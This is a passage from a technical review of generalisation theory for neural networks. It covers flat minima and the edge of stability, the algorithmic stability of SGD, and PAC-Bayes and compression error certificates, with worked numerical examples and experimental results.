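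The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 examples. The true function was linear in ten inputs, and the label noise had variance 1.

| | Large steps | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Share of the data that activates a neuron | 10% or less | All neurons stay active |
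| Mean squared error against the true function, on the training inputs | 1.105 | 0.055 |

In the large-step run, the sharpness oscillated around 2/0.9, or about 2.2, so training was at the edge of stability. The network's error was about as large as the variance of the noise, as one would expect if it had memorised the noisy labels. The run with weight decay recovered the linear function almost exactly.

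The comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it does not separate their effects. A separate experiment with five inputs varied only the step size and adjusted the training time to match. Larger steps left more neurons active on only a small subset of the data, and the weights of the remaining active neurons grew.

Liang and colleagues also measured how fast the error falls as the dataset grows from 32 to 512 examples. With five inputs and no weight decay, it fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times the data. With weight decay and a smaller step size, it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so halving it would take at most four times the data. The datasets and networks were small, but the measured exponent of 0.1 is close to the 0.096 that the theory guarantees for the mean squared error.

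### The shape of the data

Real data rarely fill a ball evenly. Photographs of handwritten digits, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies how the bounds change with the distribution of the inputs. If the data lie on a fixed number of m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, the bound shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m and not on d. For data on a set of lines, m is 1 and halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, whether the inputs have ten dimensions or 500.

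This happens because only part of a neuron's weight vector affects its output on data that lie on a line. The neuron's boundary cuts each line in at most one point, whatever its orientation, so it can isolate small groups of examples in far fewer ways than when the data fill a ball.

Data on the surface of a sphere are the opposite case. A flat boundary can separate any single point from all the others, so one neuron can memorise one example. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that a network with at most n neurons can fit n examples on a sphere, with any labels between −D and D, at a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, so the network is stable for any step size up to about 1.99. A network can therefore be this flat and still fit random labels. However, if the hidden neurons have no adjustable thresholds and the data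 cover the sphere uniformly, stable networks do generalise, at a rate of about n^(−1/4).

Training behaved as the theory predicts. With 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 against the true function, so it had fitted the noise. The same training on points from 20 lines gave an error of 0.07. In another test, with 30,000 examples, a network fitted noisy labels quickly when the inputs were Gaussian but went tens of thousands of steps without fitting them when the inputs were MNIST digits. Errors on the digits were largest for images near the edge of the dataset, where the theory constrains the network least.

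The MNIST result helps explain why networks take longer to memorise noise on real images than on random ones. It is a comparison rather than a guarantee, because MNIST only roughly resembles a set of low-dimensional balls.

### Classification with logistic loss

All the results on stable functions so far use squared error. Most classifiers use cross-entropy (logistic loss when there are two classes), which flattens out once predictions are confident. Qiao and Wang show that this breaks the link between flatness and generalisation, even with one input.

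They take n equally spaced inputs and give them any labels, which can be pure noise. A two-layer ReLU network can predict every label correctly with a confidence score of γ, and the sharpness is then at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 when γ = 10 and about 0.0004 when γ = 20. The network can therefore become arbitrarily flat by becoming more confident in labels it has memorised. With squared error and one input, by contrast, every network that fits noisy labels perfectly is sharp.

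Flatness still helps between the leftmost and rightmost inputs with uncertain predictions, where it limits changes in slope much as it does for squared error. Qiao and Wang prove a much better rate in the interior of this region, where the excess loss (the loss beyond that of the true function) falls as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible rate for the problem. The result requires that the network already generalises to some extent, for instance because its weights do not grow too fast with n, and that training fits the data in the region at least as well as the true function does.

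In the simulations, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the overconfident solutions, especially with more data. Those solutions are flatter than the ones training found, so flatness cannot explain this result. The explanation must involve the path gradient descent takes, which this theory does not analyse.

### The sharpness dimension of chaotic training

At the edge of stability, training may keep moving around a bounded set of weights instead of settling at a minimum. Small differences between two runs can then grow quickly, as in chaotic systems. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the generalisation gap for the whole attractor, the set of weights that training keeps visiting.

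The sharpness dimension defined by Tuci and colleagues depends on how much a single step stretches or shrinks small differences between weights. Gradient descent multiplies the size of a difference along a direction with curvature S by |1 − ηS|. Tuci and colleagues rank these factors from largest to smallest and take the logarithm of each, using the largest value anywhere on the attractor and averaging over the random batches. The sharpness dimension is the number of logarithms one can add, starting from the largest, before the total becomes negative, plus the fraction of the next logarithm that would bring the total to exactly zero.

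Suppose η = 0.01 and a network has three directions with curvatures 210, 5 and 20. The factors are 1.1, 0.95 and 0.8, and their logarithms are about 0.095, −0.051 and −0.223. The first two logarithms add up to 0.044, and adding the third makes the total negative. The sharpness dimension is therefore 2 + 0.044/0.223, or about 2.2, which is less than the number of parameters, 3. One direction expands, but the others contract enough to confine training to a smaller set.

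If the loss always lies between 0 and B, the main term of the bound is

2B√(4 × dimension × ln(1/δ) / n)

where δ is a small distance that sets how finely the proof covers the attractor. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this term is below B only if the dimension is less than about 800. That is a demanding requirement, because a direction with no curvature has a factor of 1 and adds a whole dimension. Tuci and colleagues note that near-zero eigenvalues dominate the spectrum of real networks. The sharpness dimension can be smaller than the number of parameters and still be far too large for a useful bound. The bound also contains a term for how much the attractor depends on the training data, although a second version replaces this with a stability condition.

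Computing the dimension requires the complete Hessian spectrum, not just the largest eigenvalue. Tuci and colleagues calculated the spectrum directly for a network with 12,960 parameters, whose Hessian has about 168 million entries. This was not possible for a network with 278,800 parameters, so they used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates the distribution of eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by many random vectors. They applied the same method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but say the computation is still demanding for very large models.

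These experiments tested whether the sharpness dimension rises and falls with the generalisation gap, but not whether the bound is tight. In the smallest network, trained on MNIST at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension tracked the gap better than the alternatives did, while the largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In the larger MNIST network, the sharpness dimension tracked the gap best across all settings, but another measure did slightly better when only one setting varied at a time.

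With GPT-2 and the AdamW optimiser, sharper models tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the reverse of what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. The smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension still correlated positively with the gap. The theory does not yet cover adaptive optimisers, so the AdamW result does not test the theorem.

### The cost in data

The rates for two-layer ReLU networks imply very different data requirements. The figures below ignore logarithmic factors and assume each theorem's conditions hold.

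| Setting | How the limit on the error or gap falls | Data needed to halve that limit |
|---|---|---|
| One input, squared error, away from the edges of the data | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |
| One input, logistic loss, within the uncertain region | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Data on a fixed set of lines, any number of inputs | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Ten inputs filling a ball | No faster than n^(−2/11) | At least 45 times |
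| 100 inputs filling a ball | No faster than n^(−2/101) | At least 10¹⁵ times |
| Data on a sphere, neurons with adjustable thresholds | No guarantee | No amount is enough |
| Weight decay instead of flatness, any number of inputs filling a ball | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |

Flatness strongly guarantees generalisation for a smooth function of one input, but the guarantee is very weak for a function of many inputs unless the data have a simpler structure. If CIFAR-10 images were spread throughout a ball in their 3,072-dimensional input space, flatness could not explain how networks learn to classify them from only 50,000 examples. The structure of the images, the depth of the networks or some other bias of the training process must also contribute. No theorem discussed here covers a deep network trained on real images.

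## Whether replacing one training example changes the trained model

Algorithmic stability describes how much the whole training procedure depends on any single example, unlike flatness, which describes the minimum where training ends. If the procedure would produce nearly the same model without a given example, it cannot have memorised that example. Stability therefore leads to a bound on the generalisation gap that does not involve the number of possible models or the curvature at the end of training.

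### Uniform and on-average stability

Let A(S) be the model that an algorithm A produces from a training set S of n examples, and let ℓ(A(S); z) be its loss on an example z. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff defined an algorithm as ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every z,

ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z) ≤ ε

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) adapted the definition to randomised algorithms such as SGD by averaging the left-hand side over the algorithm's random choices.

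The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most ε, and the proof is short. Draw a training set S and one extra example z′ from the same distribution, and let S′ be S with its i-th example replaced by z′. The model A(S) never saw z′, so its average loss on z′ is the expected loss on new data. The model A(S′) did train on z′. Since all the examples come from the same distribution, its average loss on z′ equals the average loss of A(S) on its own i-th training example, and averaging over i gives the expected training loss. The expected gap is therefore the average of

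ℓ(A(S); z′) − ℓ(A(S′); z′)

and uniform stability limits this difference to ε.

For the algorithm that predicts the average of 1,000 labels between 0 and 1, replacing one label changes the squared error on any example by at most 0.002. The expected gap between test and training error is therefore at most 0.002. The exact expected gap is twice the variance of the labels divided by 1,000, which is never more than 0.0005. Uniform stability overestimates the gap because it is calculated for the worst training set, replacement and test example.

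On-average stability replaces all three worst cases with averages. By the proof above, it equals the expected gap for an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes an intermediate version, which averages over training sets but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test example. The paper notes that uniform stability is usually intractable to compute for deep networks, so researchers bound it using general properties of the loss and the algorithm.

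The random-label experiment shows a serious weakness of uniform stability, which must hold for every dataset, including photographs with random labels. Small Inception had a gap of about 90 percentage points on such photographs. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, ε for that training procedure is therefore at least about 0.9, even for a user whose labels are all correct. On-average stability depends on the source of the data, and with the true labels it was about 0.14. Since the network fitted every training image, it would have misclassified about one training image in seven if it had been trained with a different image in that one's place.

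### Guarantees for a single training set

The proof limits the average gap over all possible training sets, but a practitioner has only one. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For losses between 0 and 1, it is of order

ε√(n ln(1/δ)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

The second term is the sampling error of an average over n examples. The first term multiplies ε by √n, so an algorithm with ε = 1/√n gets no useful guarantee however much data it has. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reduced the first term to ε ln(n) ln(n/δ), which goes to zero when ε = 1/√n.

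The improvement matters more in theory than at common dataset sizes. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the old multiplier of ε is about 387 and the new one about 149, ignoring constants in both bounds. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet and Klochkov, 2019) strengthened the result further with a shorter proof. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that little further improvement is possible, because the worst case is at least of order ε + 1/√n.

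### Two SGD runs on nearly identical data

Hardt and colleagues bound ε for SGD by comparing two runs on datasets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random choices, with one example per step. If the loss on each example has Lipschitz constant L, moving the parameters a distance d changes that loss by at most Ld, so any bound on the distance between the two runs' parameters gives a bound on ε.

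At each step, both runs pick the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and β-smooth, its curvature S lies between 0 and β in every direction. A step with η ≤ 2/β multiplies differences by 1 − ηS, which lies between −1 and 1, so the runs do not move apart. With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, which adds at most 2ηL to the distance. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step, and multiplying the total by L gives

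ε ≤ (2L²/n)(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

With L = 1 and η = 0.01, each pass over the data adds 0.02 to this bound, regardless of the number of parameters. The bound reaches 0.2 after ten passes and 1 after fifty, at which point it is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

If the loss is strongly convex, with minimum curvature γ, each step on a shared example brings the two runs' parameters closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. Adding weight decay to a convex loss makes it strongly convex.

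### Why non-convex losses need shrinking steps

A non-convex loss can curve downwards by as much as β, and a step then multiplies the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ, even when both runs use the same example. Over T steps, these factors multiply to at most

exp(β(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

With a constant step size, the product grows exponentially with T. If the step size at step t is c/t, the step sizes add up to only about c ln T, so the product is about T^(βc), a power of T.

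Hardt and colleagues also use the fact that SGD often runs for a long time before it meets the example that differs. The chance of meeting it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the two runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are already small. Choosing t₀ to balance the two risks gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

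For L = 1, β = 100, c = 0.01 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.004. It is small mainly because the step sizes sum to only 0.14 over the 500,000 steps, so the parameters can hardly move. A constant step size of 0.01 would reach that total in 14 steps.

At realistic step sizes, the bound becomes useless almost immediately. At the edge of stability, the sharpness of the full loss is about 2/η. Because the full loss is an average over the examples, the loss on at least one example must be at least that sharp, which makes β at least 2/η and the growth factor 1 + ηβ at least 3. Ten steps can therefore multiply the distance by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With 50,000 examples, that is enough to cancel the factor 1/n that keeps the bound small, and a single pass takes 50,000 steps.

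The factor of 3 is a worst case. It requires the runs to differ, at every step, along a direction where the loss curves downwards as steeply as it curves upwards anywhere. In Cai and colleagues' language models, negative curvature after warm-up was at most a tenth as large as positive curvature, which would lower the factor at the edge to about 1.2. A difference that grew by this factor at every step would still be more than 50,000 times its original size after 60 steps, so milder curvature alone does not make the bound useful.

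Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and measured the distance between their parameters. They tested image networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a small language model. The distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. The distance and the generalisation gap often rose together, and halving the step size typically halved the gap. On ImageNet, the parameters stayed much closer when the substituted example came late in each pass rather than early, which is consistent with the proof.

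Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, so replacing one can change the model immediately. Hardt and colleagues could not prove that the method is reasonably stable on non-convex losses.

### Whether a sharper proof would help

A more careful analysis cannot remove the exponential growth without further assumptions. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs losses and pairs of datasets for which SGD is about as unstable as the bounds allow. In the table, *a* is a small constant, and the limits omit constants and logarithms.

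| Loss | Step size | Upper limit on ε | Value that ε reaches in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| Convex | Constant | T/n | T/n |
| Non-convex | a/(βt) | T^a/n^(1+a) | T^a/n^(1+a) |
| Non-convex | Constant | Exponential in T | At least exp(aT/2)/n² |

The bound in the third row improves on the original over a wide range of training times. It can also be written as (T/n)^a/n, where T/n is the number of passes over the data. With a = 0.1, increasing training from one pass to ten raises the bound by only about a quarter.

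In the worst non-convex cases, the loss is quadratic with a direction of negative curvature. The substituted example pushes the two training runs apart along that direction, and every later step enlarges the difference, as at the saddle in the two-parameter network.

In that network, though, a large distance between parameters is harmless, because runs that start close together on opposite sides of the line a = −b can end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which compute the same function. Bounding the distance between parameters is a convenient way to prove stability, but a model's predictions can be stable even when that distance is large.

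Zhang and colleagues find that linear models with convex losses need little regularisation to be stable if the inputs vary enough in every direction they span. On-average stability is then of order 1/n for any number of steps, provided the step size is sufficiently small and there is a weight penalty, which can be as small as order 1/n⁴.

### Bounds that depend on the data

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse on-average stability for a single pass over the data. For non-convex losses, they replace the global limit β with a quantity that depends mainly on the gradient noise, the expected loss at the starting point, and the average curvature of the examples' losses there. The bound is better when training starts in a flat region with low loss. This favours starting from a network already trained on a related task, and offers a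 way to choose between several such networks before training.

One experiment compared the data-dependent bound with the uniform bound on a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters, trained on MNIST. The data-dependent bound was about ten times smaller, and starting from partly trained weights reduced it further. But both calculations treated the largest gradient and curvature seen during training as global limits. The theorem behind the data-dependent bound also requires very small steps of size c/t. With the measured curvature β of about 1,700, a pass over 60,000 images needs c below roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the experiment used 10⁻³. The comparison therefore illustrates how the formulas differ but does not provide a valid guarantee for this network.

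*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) analyses a single training run. It splits the change in a test prediction into two parts: the effect of the replaced example's gradient at the start of training, and the effect of the replacement on how errors on all the other examples later influence the prediction. Both can in principle be computed for a given run, so this approach avoids the worst-case growth factor, but the result applies only to that run.

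### Larger steps in homogeneous networks

Most attempts to allow larger steps add noise to SGD, assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition or do not bound the loss. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a property of the architecture. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^H. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with H equal to the number of layers. Normalising the weights in some of the layers lowers H.

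In a two-class problem, the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output, so the size of the weights does not affect it. Ma and colleagues therefore track only the direction of the weight vector w. The effective step size for this direction is η‖w‖^(H−2), or η‖w‖ when H = 3. With their loss, the weights shrink during training, so η can decay like 1/√t while the effective step size decays like 1/t, as the stability proof requires. At step 10,000, a 1/√t schedule allows steps 100 times larger than a 1/t schedule does. In their tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the slower decay also gave faster training and higher test accuracy.

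The gap is at most of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m is a constant that depends on the problem. This bound covers repeated passes over the data. It requires a loss that is bounded, Lipschitz and approximately smooth once the weights are rescaled to length 1. It also requires noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest loss achievable on new data. The last condition excludes networks that memorise noisy labels, which is the case that most needs explaining.

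In *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, Cayci (2025) proves a uniform stability bound for a method that rescales each step using an estimate of curvature. The bound improves as the network gets wider and as the smallest eigenvalue of that estimate rises, but it applies only to wide networks with smooth activations in the lazy regime.

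### Momentum, heavy-tailed noise and rounding

Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) shows that the harm is limited for smooth, convex, non-negative losses. It uses on-average model stability, which measures the mean squared distance between the trained parameters before and after one training example is replaced. With momentum coefficient m, the bounds match those for plain SGD up to a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 for m = 0.9 and 1,000 for m = 0.99.

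The result covers standard and Nesterov momentum and does not require a Lipschitz loss. With suitable step sizes, the expected loss on new data comes within order 1/√n of the best possible, which is the optimal rate. The result does not extend to non-convex losses. Even for convex losses, earlier work cited by Lei and colleagues found that the uniform stability of Nesterov's full-batch method can worsen exponentially with the number of steps.

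Heavy-tailed gradient noise raises a different difficulty. Occasional gradients are so large that the variance may be infinite, which rules out the usual proofs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the p-th power of the noise has a finite average, for some p between 1 and 2. They cover smooth non-convex losses and versions of SGD that either cap the length of each gradient or rescale it to a fixed length. Their bound is of order

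ε + n^(−(p−1)/p)

where ε now measures how much one replacement changes the gradient of the loss on any example. Halving the second term takes four times as much data when p = 2, eight times when p = 1.5 and 64 times when p = 1.2.

The bound limits the difference between the gradients of the training loss and the expected loss on new data, but not the difference between the losses themselves. A model with a small gradient can still perform poorly.

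Rounding can also destroy stability, even for a convex loss. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) study parameters restricted to an evenly spaced grid, with each update rounded to the nearest grid point. In their central case, there is one parameter and each training example is 0 or 1. Full-batch gradient descent moves the parameter by an amount proportional to the share of ones.

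Suppose the grid spacing is 0.01 and each update before rounding is 0.01 times the share of ones. With 500 ones among 1,001 examples, the update is just below 0.005 and rounds to zero, so the parameter never moves. Changing one example from 0 to 1 raises the update to just above 0.005, which rounds to 0.01, so the parameter moves by 0.01 at every step. After 1,000 steps the two runs are 10 apart, whereas exact arithmetic would leave them 0.01 apart.

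A random dataset is this close to the rounding threshold with probability of order 1/√n. For convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses, the gap of full-batch gradient descent can therefore grow as T/√n instead of T/n. Shin and Park prove a matching upper bound when there are only two possible examples. Uniform stability, which is measured on the worst dataset, can grow as T regardless of n, so it gives no useful guarantee.

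SGD is less sensitive because the changed example directly affects only the steps that use it, though those effects can carry into later steps. Its uniform stability is of order T/n with one parameter and T²/n with more. Rounding up or down at random avoids the sharp threshold, but the gap can then increase with the number of parameters. These results suggest a possible problem for low-precision training of neural networks, but they were derived for fixed-point numbers and convex losses and may not describe that training accurately.

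### What retraining reveals

Networks can change between training runs even when the data stay the same, which complicates measuring stability by retraining without one example. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), slightly changing one initial weight made pairs of briefly trained networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of predictions, compared with about 8.5 per cent for pairs with completely different random seeds. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 training runs of an image generator with identical data and seeds, in which only the rounding errors of parallel computation differed. The final weights still typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their norm.

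This variation can easily hide the effect of a single example. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured how much removing each training example changed the results on 200 test examples. Repeating the measurements with another seed, data order or batch size gave scores whose average correlation with the first set was never above 0.15 and was sometimes below 0.01.

None of this proves that training is unstable under the definition, which averages the loss over the algorithm's random choices before comparing datasets. Two runs can disagree on many individual predictions while the average loss on each example stays nearly the same. Proofs that track the distance between two particular runs will not show this kind of stability. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) similarly distinguishes an example's effect in one run from its average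 effect over many.

Estimates for individual examples show that a trained model is much more sensitive to some than to others. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) finds that, for most examples, removing the example barely changes the model's prediction on it, and that a small fraction of examples accounts for most of the large changes. The sensitive images often look ambiguous or mislabelled. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) finds that networks also memorise rare but correctly labelled examples, and that this noticeably improves accuracy on similar test images. Making a network less sensitive to every example could therefore make it worse on rare cases.

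Average sensitivity tracks generalisation closely in a setting where researchers can calculate it exactly. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) uses a kernel model, equivalent to an infinitely wide five-layer network in the lazy regime, with 20,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. A formula gives the leave-one-out error, the average error on each example after training on all the others. As the researchers randomised more of the labels, this error matched the test error almost perfectly. Uniform stability cannot reflect this change because its value is the same for all labels.

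For finite networks, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit the data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. It proves that such a network is stable if it contains a stable sub-network followed by a layer whose weight matrix is close to low rank. In experiments with fully connected networks, the researchers replaced part of the training set and retrained from the same initial weights. The outputs changed less as the dataset grew, at similar rates for the sub-networks and the whole network. These networks had no bias terms, and the researchers have yet to establish whether larger architectures meet the conditions.

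*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that some models generalise well even though replacing one training example can change them substantially. This happens when the changes affect inputs that occur too rarely to contribute much to the average error, so a large worst-case sensitivity is not evidence of a large generalisation gap.

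Measurements that need less computation may make the average effects easier to study. The method in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) predicts how a model would behave without a chosen part of its training data. It needs a preparatory computation larger than ordinary training, but then avoids retraining for each prediction. The method relies on its own stability assumption, which Gunn has so far checked only in minimal experiments with a very small language model. Measured stability can also be used directly to compute an error bound, and the certificate in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) does this by combining it with error on held-out data.

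## Error bounds computed for real networks, and how tight they are

A certificate is a generalisation bound computed as a number for a particular trained model. Uniform stability rarely gives a useful certificate for SGD at realistic step sizes. Most certificates for neural networks are instead based on how much information is needed to describe the trained model.

### Models that fit in a few bits

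The bound based on counting candidate models applies the same penalty to every model. A compression bound applies a smaller penalty to models with short descriptions. It requires a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that gives each possible model its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a result in information theory, then guarantees that 2^(−C), where C is the length of a model's string, sums to at most 1 over all models.

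Take first a single model chosen in advance. With n training examples, the probability that its error on new data exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Now allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−C). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects. Solving exp(−2nt²) = δ × 2^(−C) for t gives

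error on new data ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound in this form. With n = 50,000, ten million weights stored in 16 bits each give a penalty (the square-root term) of about 33, so this bound is as vacuous as the one from counting. For a penalty of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence, the whole description must fit in about 1,440 bits, enough for 90 such weights.

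A short description can be enough to reproduce a network's millions of weights. To get such a description, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained only along a small number of directions in the space of weights, then rounded the result to a few distinct values. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which may be less accurate than one trained without these restrictions.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

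PAC-Bayes bounds apply to models chosen at random. The researcher fixes one distribution over models, the prior P, before looking at the data, and chooses a second, the posterior Q, after training. Each prediction uses a model drawn from Q, which is usually the trained network with random noise added to its weights. The bound therefore applies to this noisy version of the network.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard version, which goes back to McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

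average error on new data ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q moves away from P. If Q puts all its probability on one model, and P gives that model probability 2^(−C), the divergence is C ln 2. The compression bound is therefore a special case, apart from a small logarithmic term.

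If P and Q are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence between them equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If the centres are 10 apart and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the penalty is 0.22. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 halves the penalty to 0.11, but may also make the network less accurate. The bound is small only if the network stays accurate under noise that is large compared with the distance its weights have moved.

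The bound also depends heavily on where the prior is centred. *Information on trajectories* (2026) gives an example for the last layer of a deep network whose held-out risk was 0.078. The bound was 41.7 with a prior centred on zero and 0.153 with one centred on trained weights. The standard theorem allows the second prior only if those weights were trained on data that the bound does not use.

A sharper version of the theorem also takes account of how small the training error is. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, use it in the form

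q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where q is the average training error and p the average error on new data. The largest p that satisfies the inequality is the bound. With q = 0 and a 1,440-bit description, p is at most about 2 per cent, where the square-root version gives 10. The improvement arises because an outcome that almost never happens also varies little from sample to sample.

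The choice of inequality can affect how tight a bound is in practice. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several inequalities on language models used for safety oversight, and a generalised form of Catoni's inequality gives the tightest certificates.

### Certificates for noisy and compressed networks

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy applied PAC-Bayes to a noisy network with an error of about 2.5 per cent on MNIST, and obtained a bound of about 17 per cent. By 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 2.3 per cent for a noisy network with a test error of 1.4 per cent. Compression bounds improved too, from about 46 per cent in work by Zhou and colleagues in 2019 to 11.6 per cent in work by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022. These figures come from a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space*. The compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues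 were much looser on harder image collections, at 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90 per cent, and 94.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 99 per cent.

Error bounds for uncompressed networks can still exceed 100 per cent, which makes them uninformative. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a bound of 946.8 per cent for a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.82 per cent on MNIST. The paper's own method, which uses distributions over data instead of weights, gives a bound of 8.78 per cent.

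Researchers can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound by choosing the prior using part of the training data. They train a network on perhaps 60 per cent of the examples, centre the prior on that network, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. The bound is valid, but Lampert and colleagues point out that in deeper networks the posterior stays close to such a prior. Computing the bound then amounts to testing the prior on held-out data, and the result doesn't explain why the prior generalises.

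After Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 60 or 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, the divergence between prior and posterior was only 1.62, compared with 5,000 in the example above. In a similar experiment with compression, they first trained on half the data. The bound was then lowest for an update of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all.

Lampert and colleagues learn the prior without holding data back. They use differentially private SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise so that no single example can have much influence. The bound includes an extra term for how much the prior could reveal about the training set.

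For CIFAR-10 networks with up to 13.2 million weights, this method gave error bounds of about 72 to 85 per cent. Priors chosen without any data gave vacuous bounds for the two larger networks. The new bounds are not far above the training errors, which were 53 to 78 per cent. Preventing the prior from memorising examples also prevented the networks from learning the task well.

### Certifying the network that people use

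The network that people deploy normally has neither added noise nor heavily compressed weights. Bazinet and colleagues certify it through a surrogate, which is a second model with a tight bound of its own. The deployed network can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The researchers tried several surrogates for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84 per cent on CIFAR-10. A noisy surrogate gave a bound of 28.13 per cent, of which 14.04 points came from the surrogate's own PAC-Bayes bound and the rest from disagreement. A compressed surrogate gave 35.06 per cent.

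They also tried surrogates that depend on only some of the training examples. If an algorithm can rebuild a model from a small subset, the remaining examples can act as a test set, provided the bound includes a penalty for choosing the subset. One such method gave error bounds of 3.90 per cent on MNIST and 57.13 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 result, 17.36 per cent, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset. Because that subset was chosen independently of the examples' contents, the surrogate's bound needed no penalty and was an ordinary test-set bound.

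Even the looser bounds are far tighter than those from older methods that apply directly to the unmodified network. One such older bound, based on the size of the weights, was 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent for the same ResNet-18. When a network's weights are rounded to save memory, how often the two versions disagree can also bound the loss in accuracy, even if neither version has a useful error bound.

### A certificate from the network's own features

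In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour classifier as a surrogate that needs no training. The last hidden layer of an image network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. The classifier labels a new image by a majority vote among the few training images with the most similar features.

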